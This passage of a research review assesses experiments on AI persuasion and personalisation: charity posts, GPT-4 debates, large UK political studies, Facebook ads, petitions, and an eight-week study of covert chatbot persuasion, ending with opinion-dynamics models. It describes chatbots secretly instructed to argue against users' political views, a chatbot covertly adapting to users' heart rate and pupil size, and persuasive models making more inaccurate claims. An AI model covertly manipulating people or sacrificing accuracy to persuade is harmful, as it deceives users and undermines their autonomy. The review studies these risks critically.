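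In the first experiment, with 658 people, the falsely personalised posts received the least money, and correctly personalised posts had no significant advantage over general ones. In the second, with 642 people, correct personalisation helped. The table shows the average share of the bonus that each type of post received in the second experiment, and the persuasiveness ratings (from 1 to 7) of the posts written by GPT-4.5.

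| Type of post | Share of bonus, all posts | Rating, GPT-4.5 posts |
|---|---|---|
| General | 11.1% | 4.94 |
| Correctly personalised | 13.7% | 4.93 |
| Falsely personalised | 11.0% | 4.55 |

Correct personalisation raised donations without raising the posts' persuasiveness ratings, and false personalisation lowered only the ratings. Across all posts, ratings and donations correlated at only .38. A charity that chose its posts by these ratings would have seen no reason to personalise them.

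Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation worked better in the second experiment because the human writers wrote for people like themselves, whereas those in the first had to imagine many different groups. But the GPT-4.5 posts were the same in both experiments, and the effect of personalising on donations did not differ significantly between human and AI posts. The different results may therefore be partly due to chance.

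The gain was also small, about a quarter of a cent per post. Because the six charities competed for the same 10 cents, a personalised post could have taken money from the other charities without making anyone more generous. To find out whether personalising raises total donations, researchers would have to show some people only personalised posts and others only general ones.

### Why the results differ

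The strength of the general message explains part of the disagreement. Language models have made it harder for a personalised message to beat a general one, because they can easily write good general messages. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people chose AI advertisements over human ones 51.1% of the time when both were written for a particular personality, and 59.1% of the time when both used appeals meant for everyone. This suggests that a persuader can gain from AI without personalising. It doesn't show that the general advertisements were more persuasive than the personalised ones, because the two figures come from separate experiments with different kinds of advertisement.

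Tappin and colleagues nevertheless found a large gain over a strong general message. Their targeting used evidence of how similar people had responded to the same advertisements, which the language models did not use. A person's age or party is only a rough guide to which argument will work, so even correct facts about someone can lead a writer to the wrong message. The accuracy of those facts also matters. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, the general messages were about twice as persuasive as those tailored to incorrect facts about the recipient, a statistically significant difference.

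The choice of trait may matter too, but the evidence is less clear. Matz and colleagues had more success personalising messages by openness and extraversion than Hackenburg and Margetts had with demographics and politics, perhaps because personality is more closely related to people's reasons for liking a message. But the two teams also used different comparisons and outcomes, so the choice of trait may not explain the difference. When Hackenburg and Margetts compared their ten characteristics with each other, none was a significantly better basis for a message than the rest.

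Personalised messages have often done better in studies that ask people to rate messages than in studies that measure changes in attitude. *Sensed but Not Told* treats ratings and attitude change as separate outcomes, partly because earlier experiments had changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. But the use of ratings can't explain all the positive results, since Tappin and colleagues measured attitudes and Caffier and colleagues measured donations.

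Tailoring a written political message to a reader's demographics most likely gains between zero and about 1 percentage point over a good general message from the same language model. That estimate comes mainly from tests of GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. A better model might predict more accurately what will persuade a particular person, but it should also write a better general message, so the advantage of personalising could grow or shrink. For a campaign with a limited budget, testing several general messages is probably still the better first investment, and the same tests can show whether different groups prefer different messages.

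## Whether conversation with an AI makes personalisation more effective

A chatbot can personalise its message in two ways. It can use facts supplied before the conversation, such as a person's age, party or earlier opinions. Unlike a leaflet, it can also adapt to what the person says, which requires no data about them beforehand. For example, if a chatbot is arguing for home insulation and the person objects that they rent their flat, it can drop its argument about resale value and explain how to approach a landlord.

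Researchers can measure the value of the supplied facts by comparing conversations in which the model has them with conversations in which it doesn't. The effect of adaptation is harder to isolate, because a conversation may also persuade better than a leaflet by lasting longer, holding people's attention and containing more arguments. Researchers could separate adaptation from these other factors by showing some people the transcript of a conversation that the AI had with somebody else. The largest experiments have instead compared conversations with short written messages.

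### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether debaters are more persuasive in live debates when they are given facts about the other person. They recruited 900 people in the United States to each debate a human or GPT-4 online for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers assigned topics and sides at random. An earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), gives examples of the topics, from whether the penny should stay in circulation to whether colleges should consider race in admissions.

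Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table compares the odds that they ended up agreeing more with their opponent's side, with debates against a human without data as the baseline.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
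| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% is an increase in odds, not in the number of people persuaded. If 30% of those who debated a human ended up on the opponent's side, an 81.2% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 44%, not 54%. The 81.2% also combines the effect of replacing the human with GPT-4 and the effect of providing data, because it compares GPT-4 when it had data to a human who had none.

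Salvi and colleagues also report this result as GPT-4 with data being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which is 1.812 / (1 + 1.812). This figure excludes ties between GPT-4 and the human, which are likely to be common on a five-point scale. If 40% of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would win about 39% of all comparisons and the human about 21%.

To isolate the effect of personalisation, we can compare GPT-4 with data to GPT-4 without it. GPT-4 did better with data, but the difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04). Dividing the two odds ratios gives about 49% higher odds with data, and the p-value implies a confidence interval from almost no benefit to more than double the odds. This is some evidence that the six facts helped, but it is much weaker than the 81.2% figure suggests.

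It is unclear how personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between its arguments with and without the data, and suspect that it raised different issues when it had the data. The same data did not detectably help human opponents, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use it.

The experiment had no group that skipped the debate, so it shows which opponents did better but not how much any of them persuaded people. In every condition except GPT-4 with data, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Someone who spends ten minutes defending school uniforms may come to like them more, and GPT-4 may have succeeded partly by preventing this.

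### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller benefit in three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

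The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and written reasons for it, in the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with those participants' ratings, reasons and nine facts such as age and party.
- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to use the same kinds of data to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply.

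On average, personalising added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method of personalising added more than 1 point in any experiment. The sample was large enough to detect this benefit, but other changes had larger effects.

| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
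| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using a reward model to choose the replies of two open-source models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation with GPT-4o instead of showing a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Adding a reward model gained only about 0.6 points for models that were already highly trained, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

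The advantage of conversation over a written message did not appear in the smaller study by Argyle and colleagues, which used short conversations with GPT-4. The advantage also doesn't show how much adaptation contributed, because a nine-minute conversation contains far more material than a 200-word message.

Hackenburg and colleagues take the small benefit of personalisation as support for the view that people respond similarly. But participants could also tell an unpersonalised model what they thought and why. If Ben explains in his first message why he opposes a policy, a model given his reasons beforehand has little more information than one that wasn't. The 0.43-point benefit therefore measures only what the data added to what people revealed in conversation.

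This can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from personal data even in written messages, which readers couldn't answer. But it does mean that people could differ more than the small benefit from a profile first suggests.

### Information instead of personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that much of the models' persuasiveness came from dense information. They compared eight sets of instructions, and the one that emphasised facts and evidence worked best. Instructions to use moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing is a form of matching, so this result is evidence against one popular way of personalising, at least as these models carried it out.

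They also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all the conditions in the experiments, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. These are associations, and instructions that produce more claims may also change a conversation in other ways.

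Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They first compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, it also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did.

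The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

Slowing the AI down also lowered people's ratings of how understood they felt by about 7 points out of 100, and of how much they enjoyed the conversation by about 6. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell more, by almost 12 points each. Information is therefore the most likely source of the advantage, though perhaps not the only one.

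Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the effect, people may treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or more claims may make a person more likely to come across the ones they are most receptive to.

In that third case, an AI could benefit from fit without knowing anything about the recipient. Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of particularly appealing to a given person. The chance that at least one of 12 claims does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With 37 claims, it is 85%. A persuader who knows what appeals to each person could use far fewer words but might persuade few additional people. Personal data should then help more when an AI can make only a few claims, which researchers could test by giving personal data to the slowed-down version.

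#### The cost in accuracy

The more persuasive models and instructions in the 2025 experiments also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, but that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

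False claims don't seem to explain why these conversations are persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so people apparently did little to filter out the false ones.

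### When personal details help and when they distract

Personal data may be more useful for private decisions than for political opinions. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the evidence supported more than one ranking. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance.

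For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments to suit their demographics and values. This raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). The recommendation, evidence and order of the argument stayed the same, so better evidence can't explain the difference. Matching the AI's manner to the participant's personality, which the researchers varied separately, had no reliable effect on the rankings.

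People who received the personalised arguments said they felt more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness were not detectably higher. As in the charity experiment by Caffier and colleagues, people's choices showed an effect that their ratings did not.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found the opposite in *Personalized to Persuade*. Their 407 participants read that experts wanted to set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city, then talked to an AI that used prepared arguments against the experts. One version of the AI explained these arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Another used a warm tone, with praise and emojis, and a third did both.

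The plain version reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding only personal analogies weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and so did adding only warmth. The version with both reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. The choice of version had no detectable effect on decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the AI.

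These two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of personal detail. A person's values can affect how much risk they want to take with an investment, but a fondness for gardening has no bearing on how much a flood barrier will cost. Yazan and colleagues suggest that analogies to such interests may have diluted the arguments or made the attempt to persuade more obvious. The studies also differed in their tasks and outcomes, so this explanation needs a direct test.

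*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that it is more useful to ask which kind of personalisation helps most, and by how much, than whether personalisation can help at all. Its reason is that a persuader with personal data has more options than one without. This is fair for an ideal persuader, who could ignore irrelevant facts, but the AI in the flood experiment couldn't, because its instructions required it to mention the participant's background.

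Yazan and colleagues also warn against crediting personalisation with effects it may not have caused. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but every conversation was personalised, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of personalisation. In three experiments on voters by Lin and colleagues, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy when the researchers analysed the conversations afterwards. In a fourth, they added a group whose conversations were not personalised and found no significant difference.

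### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

During a conversation, an AI could also adapt to signals that people don't mean to send. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received these measurements and adapted its tone. The researchers disclosed this only halfway through.

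Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Across all four conversations, they moved towards its position in 53% of the conversations in which it had the measurements and 26% of the others. The average difference in movement was 0.57 points, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07.

These effects are large for such a small study, and the design leaves their cause uncertain. The chatbot with measurements was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, while the other version was not. It asked fewer questions too, with question marks in 68% of its replies rather than 92%. A more assertive chatbot might persuade people better even without data on their pupils. Giving the chatbot the same instructions but another person's measurements would show whether the measurements need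 to come from the person it is talking to.

### When people don't argue back

A chatbot can adapt to objections only if people raise them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a human, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade each participant of the opposite view.

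People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing no point in arguing with an AI, because they believe it can't be persuaded, either because it has no real opinions or because its programming fixes them.

Salvi and colleagues found a similar association in their debates, where people who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing with it more. They couldn't tell whether this belief increased agreement or the reverse, since people may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. Tomaino's experiments avoid this problem by randomising which partner people were told they had.

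The label could make an AI more persuasive to almost everyone, and that gain wouldn't come from tailoring arguments to the person. It could even make tailoring harder if it leads people to say less about themselves. For example, someone who doesn't mention that they rent their flat may keep hearing arguments about its resale value. Giving the AI facts about the person might help most with people who disclose little, but none of these studies tested this.

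### Longer use and memory

Most of these experiments tested single conversations, whose effects can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the 2026 study five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But someone who talks to the same AI every day might be persuaded repeatedly, and the AI might learn what works on them.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's model had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had neither. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the model and to find it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to any of these changes.

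After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less willing to take the model's advice than the third group, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. In the group with memory, the model had no earlier conversations to draw on yet but had already been told to personalise, so those instructions may have put people off, rather than accurate knowledge of the person. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, fastest in the group with questionnaire profiles.

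Memory may have more effect on how much people reveal. The number of personal disclosures per conversation increased in all groups, but faster when the model remembered earlier sessions. Over months, this could give a persuader much more personal information to use. The experiment can't show whether it would, because it lasted only five days and the model was giving advice, not arguing for a position that people opposed.

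Earlier research provides little evidence on this question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (a standardised difference of 0.02). Only one of its 12 estimates came from personalised messages, which were used in the debates by Salvi and colleagues. The analysis covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, so the 2026 comparison with expert debaters is a better guide to what newer models can do.

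Developers are already designing systems with longer memories. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for selling insurance that keeps records of its conversations with a customer persona from year to year. The records include how well logical, emotional and credibility-based appeals have worked and how the customer has negotiated. They resemble the persuasion profiles that Kaptein and Eckles proposed for online shops, but a conversation provides far more evidence than a click because people often say why an argument didn't persuade them.

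That evidence could still mislead a persuader if people agree just to end a conversation, or if an approach that worked last year no longer works. To measure how much a long memory helps, researchers could follow regular users for months, giving some chatbots their user's real history, some another person's history and some no history. They would also need to measure opinions outside the conversations, where people have no reason to agree just to please the chatbot or end the exchange.

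## Whether differences found in experiments carry over to behaviour and daily life

In most persuasion experiments, paid participants read a message or talk to a chatbot, then give their opinion. In daily life, people scroll past advertisements, rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, and often don't act on their changed opinions. A message that works better on one kind of person in a survey may therefore make little difference to what that person buys, signs or believes a month later.

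### Personality advertisements on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field test of matching messages to personality, which consisted of three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes, the pages and topics that users had marked as favourites, but not by personality, so the researchers used Likes as a proxy. From a database of millions of users' Likes and scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire, they calculated the average personality of the people behind each Like and picked the ten Likes at each extreme. For example, they treated people who liked "Stargate" as introverts and those who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverts.

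A single Like is only a rough guide to personality, so many people must have been shown an advertisement that didn't match theirs. Matz and colleagues argue that their estimates are therefore conservative.

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for seven days. The table shows how many women bought something after each kind of advertisement.

| Audience | Advertisements for introverts | Advertisements for extraverts |
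|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 121 of 762,197 (15.9 per 100,000) | 62 of 762,218 (8.1 per 100,000) |
| Extraverts | 90 of 791,270 (11.4 per 100,000) | 117 of 814,308 (14.4 per 100,000) |

Matched advertisements raised the odds of a purchase by 54% (95% confidence interval 25% to 90%). They led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 people instead of 10, or one extra purchase for every 19,000 people reached. About 0.33% of people clicked, whether or not the advertisement matched. The effect was still useful to the retailer, which got 238 purchases from the matched advertisements and 152 from the mismatched ones for about the same money.

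However, mismatched advertisements are a weak comparison. By the same figures, showing everyone the advertisements for introverts would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000, compared with 15.1 from matching. All of that gain comes from extraverts, and the difference between their purchase rates for the two kinds of advertisement could be due to chance.

The second campaign matched advertisements for a crossword app to people's openness. It reached 84,176 people, 500 of whom installed the app. Matching raised the odds of installing by 31%, but only less open people responded better to the matched advertisement. Among them, 0.96% installed the app after seeing it, compared with 0.41% after seeing the one for more open people. Among more open people, 0.48% installed the app after the matched advertisement and 0.54% after the one for less open people. The app's maker could have shown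 everyone the advertisement for less open people and done at least as well.

The third campaign targeted people who liked games similar to the one advertised, and who turned out to be introverted on average. A slogan about winding down after a hard day persuaded 0.37% of them to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual slogan about intense action. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the new slogan may have done better partly because it was more persuasive to people in general.

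### Who saw each advertisement

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that these campaigns did not assign people to advertisements at random. Facebook's delivery system selects which members of an audience see an advertisement, favouring those who seem likely to respond. Within the introverted audience, for example, it might have shown one advertisement mainly to frequent online shoppers and the other to people who rarely buy anything. The first would then have sold more even if its wording had no effect. Delivery was uneven in the crossword campaign, where the matched advertisement reached 18,210 less open people and the mismatched one reached 8,926.

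The researchers replied that Facebook's optimisation was very unlikely to explain their results, because the effects remained when they controlled for age in the first campaign and for age and gender in the second. The pattern of purchases also gives their reply some support, since optimisation could explain it only if the delivery system had found better customers for the matched advertisements in both audiences. But the system could have done this, because it makes a separate prediction for each advertisement. Controlling for age and gender also can't remove differences in other things Facebook knows about its users, such as which advertisements they have clicked on before.

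Later evidence shows that the problem is common. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests on the platforms of Meta, Facebook's owner. The researchers include several Meta employees and Gordon, one of the three critics. An A/B test randomly divides users into groups, one for each advertisement, but the delivery system then selects which users to reach within each group, so the audiences often differed. When the researchers compared the audiences on dozens of characteristics, 22% of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

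Meta also offers a test with a control group. The system chooses people the same way for both groups but withholds the advertisement from the control group at the last moment. In 3,204 of these tests, only 0.16% of the differences exceeded 0.2. Such a test can show whether an advertisement works on the people it reaches. It doesn't fully solve the problem for research on matching, because two advertisements may have different effects simply because they reach different people.

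Giving every advertisement in an A/B test the same objective, target audience, budget, bidding and placement seems to reduce imbalance in who sees each one. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests with the strictest settings, but only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and a search of two years of tests added 17. They also point out that uneven delivery is deliberate. An advertiser wants to know what will sell in practice, including who will see it, but a psychologist studying whether the wording suits the reader needs the same kinds of people to see both versions.

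The 2017 campaigns are therefore good evidence that a company can sell more with matched advertisements than with mismatched ones, but much weaker evidence that the match itself changed what people did.

### Advertisements written by language models

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues reported a similar test of AI-written advertisements in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, presented at a 2026 conference on web and social media. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.1 to write advertisements for newspaper articles, then chose the best ones for a single travel article. They ran these on Meta's platforms for three days, in separate UK campaigns for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over.

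Each group saw one of five versions. One was an image without text, and another had text for a general audience. The other three adapted the tone to the group, added themes that might interest it, or emphasised the parts of the article most likely to appeal to it. The table shows the percentage of people who liked, shared, saved or commented on each version.

| Audience | Image only | General text | Adapted tone | Added themes | Adapted emphasis |
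|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 or over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

None of the three personalisation strategies significantly increased engagement overall, and adapting the tone reduced it among older people. Across all four groups, about 22% of people engaged with the personalised versions, compared with about 21% for both the general text and the image alone. Since adding general text to the image made so little difference, personalising that text was unlikely to make much. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because each version reached only about 600 people per group. Liking or sharing an advertisement is also a poor measure of whether it persuaded anyone.

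El Fraihi and colleagues also showed 800 people the four versions with text in surveys. Men, women and young adults most often preferred the general version, although it had done no better than the others on Meta. Older adults thought people like them would prefer the adapted tone, which had done worse among older people than the general text.

A further experiment supports the objection by Eckles, Gordon and Johnson. The researchers set no target audience and let Meta decide who would see each advertisement. Men made up 63% of the audience for the image alone, but 54% when the text addressed women. Text that addressed older people reduced the share of viewers aged 55 or over from 14% to 8%, the opposite of the intended effect. Changing only the wording of an advertisement can therefore change who sees it.

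### Changing minds and prompting action

Researchers have long judged tailored health messages by what people do, but most studies of persuasion by AI have measured only attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Participants talked to an AI for about seven minutes. It tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, while a control group discussed something unrelated. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

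The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave about 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind it. Attitudes also changed, but modestly. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organisation by 0.18.

The AI conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most petition signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, the effects on support for the petition and on signing it were almost unrelated (r = 0.05). Across the eight persuasion strategies in their second experiment, the two effects were weakly related (r = 0.18, far from statistically significant).

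These correlations are very uncertain because there were so few conditions. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Giving people facts about the issue seems to be how AI outdoes expert human persuaders at changing opinions. It was the best strategy for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies gained 23.7.

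#### One persuadability score or two?

These correlations compare conversations, not people, so they don't rule out a single score for how persuadable someone is.

| Instructions | Ana, attitude | Ana, chance of signing | Ben, attitude | Ben, chance of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts | +9 points | +15% | +3 points | +5% |
| Help to plan | +3 points | +15% | +1 point | +5% |

In a hypothetical experiment, the instruction to use facts changes attitudes by 6 points on average and the instruction to use planning changes them by 2, but both raise the chance of signing by 10 percentage points. A researcher who compared the two instructions would find no relationship between their effects on attitudes and their effects on action. Yet one participant, Ana, is three times as persuadable as another, Ben, on both measures, so a single persuadability score for each person would describe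 them well.

Another result in the petition experiments is a bigger problem for a single persuadability score. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing was mainly among people who did. This makes sense because supporters' attitudes have little room to change, but they may not have signed anything yet. Supporters would therefore look hard to persuade on a test of attitudes but easy to persuade on a test of signing.

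Even this doesn't rule out a general trait, because someone who supports a petition about pigs may oppose one about voting reform. If researchers had the same people discuss many petitions, these differences might average out, and the researchers could see whether the people whose attitudes changed most also signed the most petitions. Until then, it's uncertain how well a score based on changes of opinion, like the one from Janis and Field's ten articles, predicts who will act.

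Most large comparisons of personalised and general AI messages measured attitudes, so the small differences they found may not carry over to signatures, votes or donations. The petitions are also a fairly easy test of action, because signing took only a minute and the researchers were paying people for their attention.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the features of popular commercial chatbots and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used AI could import their preferences from another chatbot. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people were randomly assigned to one of three groups.

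In the covert group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was told to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when a topic such as jobs or taxes made it natural to do so. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions for the same eight weeks. As part of the final survey, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

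| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Attitudes, points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no vote for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect. The one-percentage-point difference in the imagined vote could easily be due to chance.

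#### Attention

One explanation is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen the topic because it relates to everyday worries about work and money. For comparison, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations.

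In McGuire's terms, this is a failure of reception. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If they affected only those people, the average effect on them would be 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the effect on the whole group but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so failed reception would explain only part of the difference.

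#### Dilution

The arguments may also have been too brief to have much effect. Sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words in the covert conversations, compared with 212 in the open ones. The covert arguments also appeared in replies about something else, so readers had little reason to think about them.

Repeated conversations didn't clearly make up for this. Velez and colleagues used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence that the extra conversations had no effect, because even if every conversation had added the same amount, the effects would have been about 0.05 standard deviations in the top third and 0.02 in the bottom third,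 a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

#### Weak prompting

Two other tests count against the explanation that the instructions or the models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not persuasive enough. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had similar instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. In a separate test with 1,000 people, open conversations about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

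The models could therefore persuade people when the conversation was about the right subject. But the researchers deliberately kept the covert instructions mild and didn't train the models to be more persuasive. A company that used stronger instructions or trained its models to persuade would probably have more effect, at the risk of losing users. Even with the mild instructions, people rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

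#### Timing

The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. These people may have differed from the rest, so this is only weak evidence that covert persuasion works briefly and then fades.

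The effect of the open conversation may also fade. Velez and colleagues had planned to question everyone again four weeks later, but cancelled this because the covert effect was so small. The tenfold gap is therefore between a fresh effect and a partly faded one, and the lasting difference could be much smaller.

#### Who was persuaded

The two methods also worked best on different people. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income more than opponents (0.42 standard deviations versus 0.22), while covert persuasion during ordinary use moved opponents more (0.06 versus 0.02). The likely reason is that the chatbot could slip in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it, and often hedged the arguments against, so supporters received fewer and weaker arguments.

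For a persuader who relies on ordinary chats, what people talk about may matter more than their personality. In the large British experiments, personalising AI conversations increased their persuasive effect by about 5%. The same improvement in the covert group would add less than 0.002 standard deviations, whereas having a persuasive conversation with everyone in that group could roughly double the effect.

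## How to model an agent that can be persuaded

Researchers who simulate how opinions spread need a rule for how much each simulated person's opinion changes after hearing from others. Developers who want to test a persuasive chatbot before real people use it need one too. The simplest rules give each agent a single number for susceptibility. More detailed models represent the agent's beliefs and how each claim in a message affects them.

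### One number per agent

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the best-known rule of this kind in 1990. It extends an older model, by Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. Friedkin and Johnsen's agents do the same, but also hold on to the opinion they started with:

new opinion = s × weighted average of others' opinions + (1 − s) × the agent's starting opinion

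Opinions usually run from 0 to 1. An agent with susceptibility s = 0 never changes its opinion, while one with s = 1 gives its starting opinion no weight. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of such models, describes the starting opinion as fixed and private, unlike the opinion the agent expresses to others.

An agent might start with an opinion of 0.2 and hear only from a source that always expresses an opinion of 1.0. If s is 0.1, the agent settles at 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If s is 0.5, it settles at 0.6. Repeating the message then has no further effect, because the source's opinion and the agent's starting opinion are both fixed.

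When agents influence each other, they take longer to settle. In this example, Ana and Ben both have an s of 0.5 and listen only to each other.

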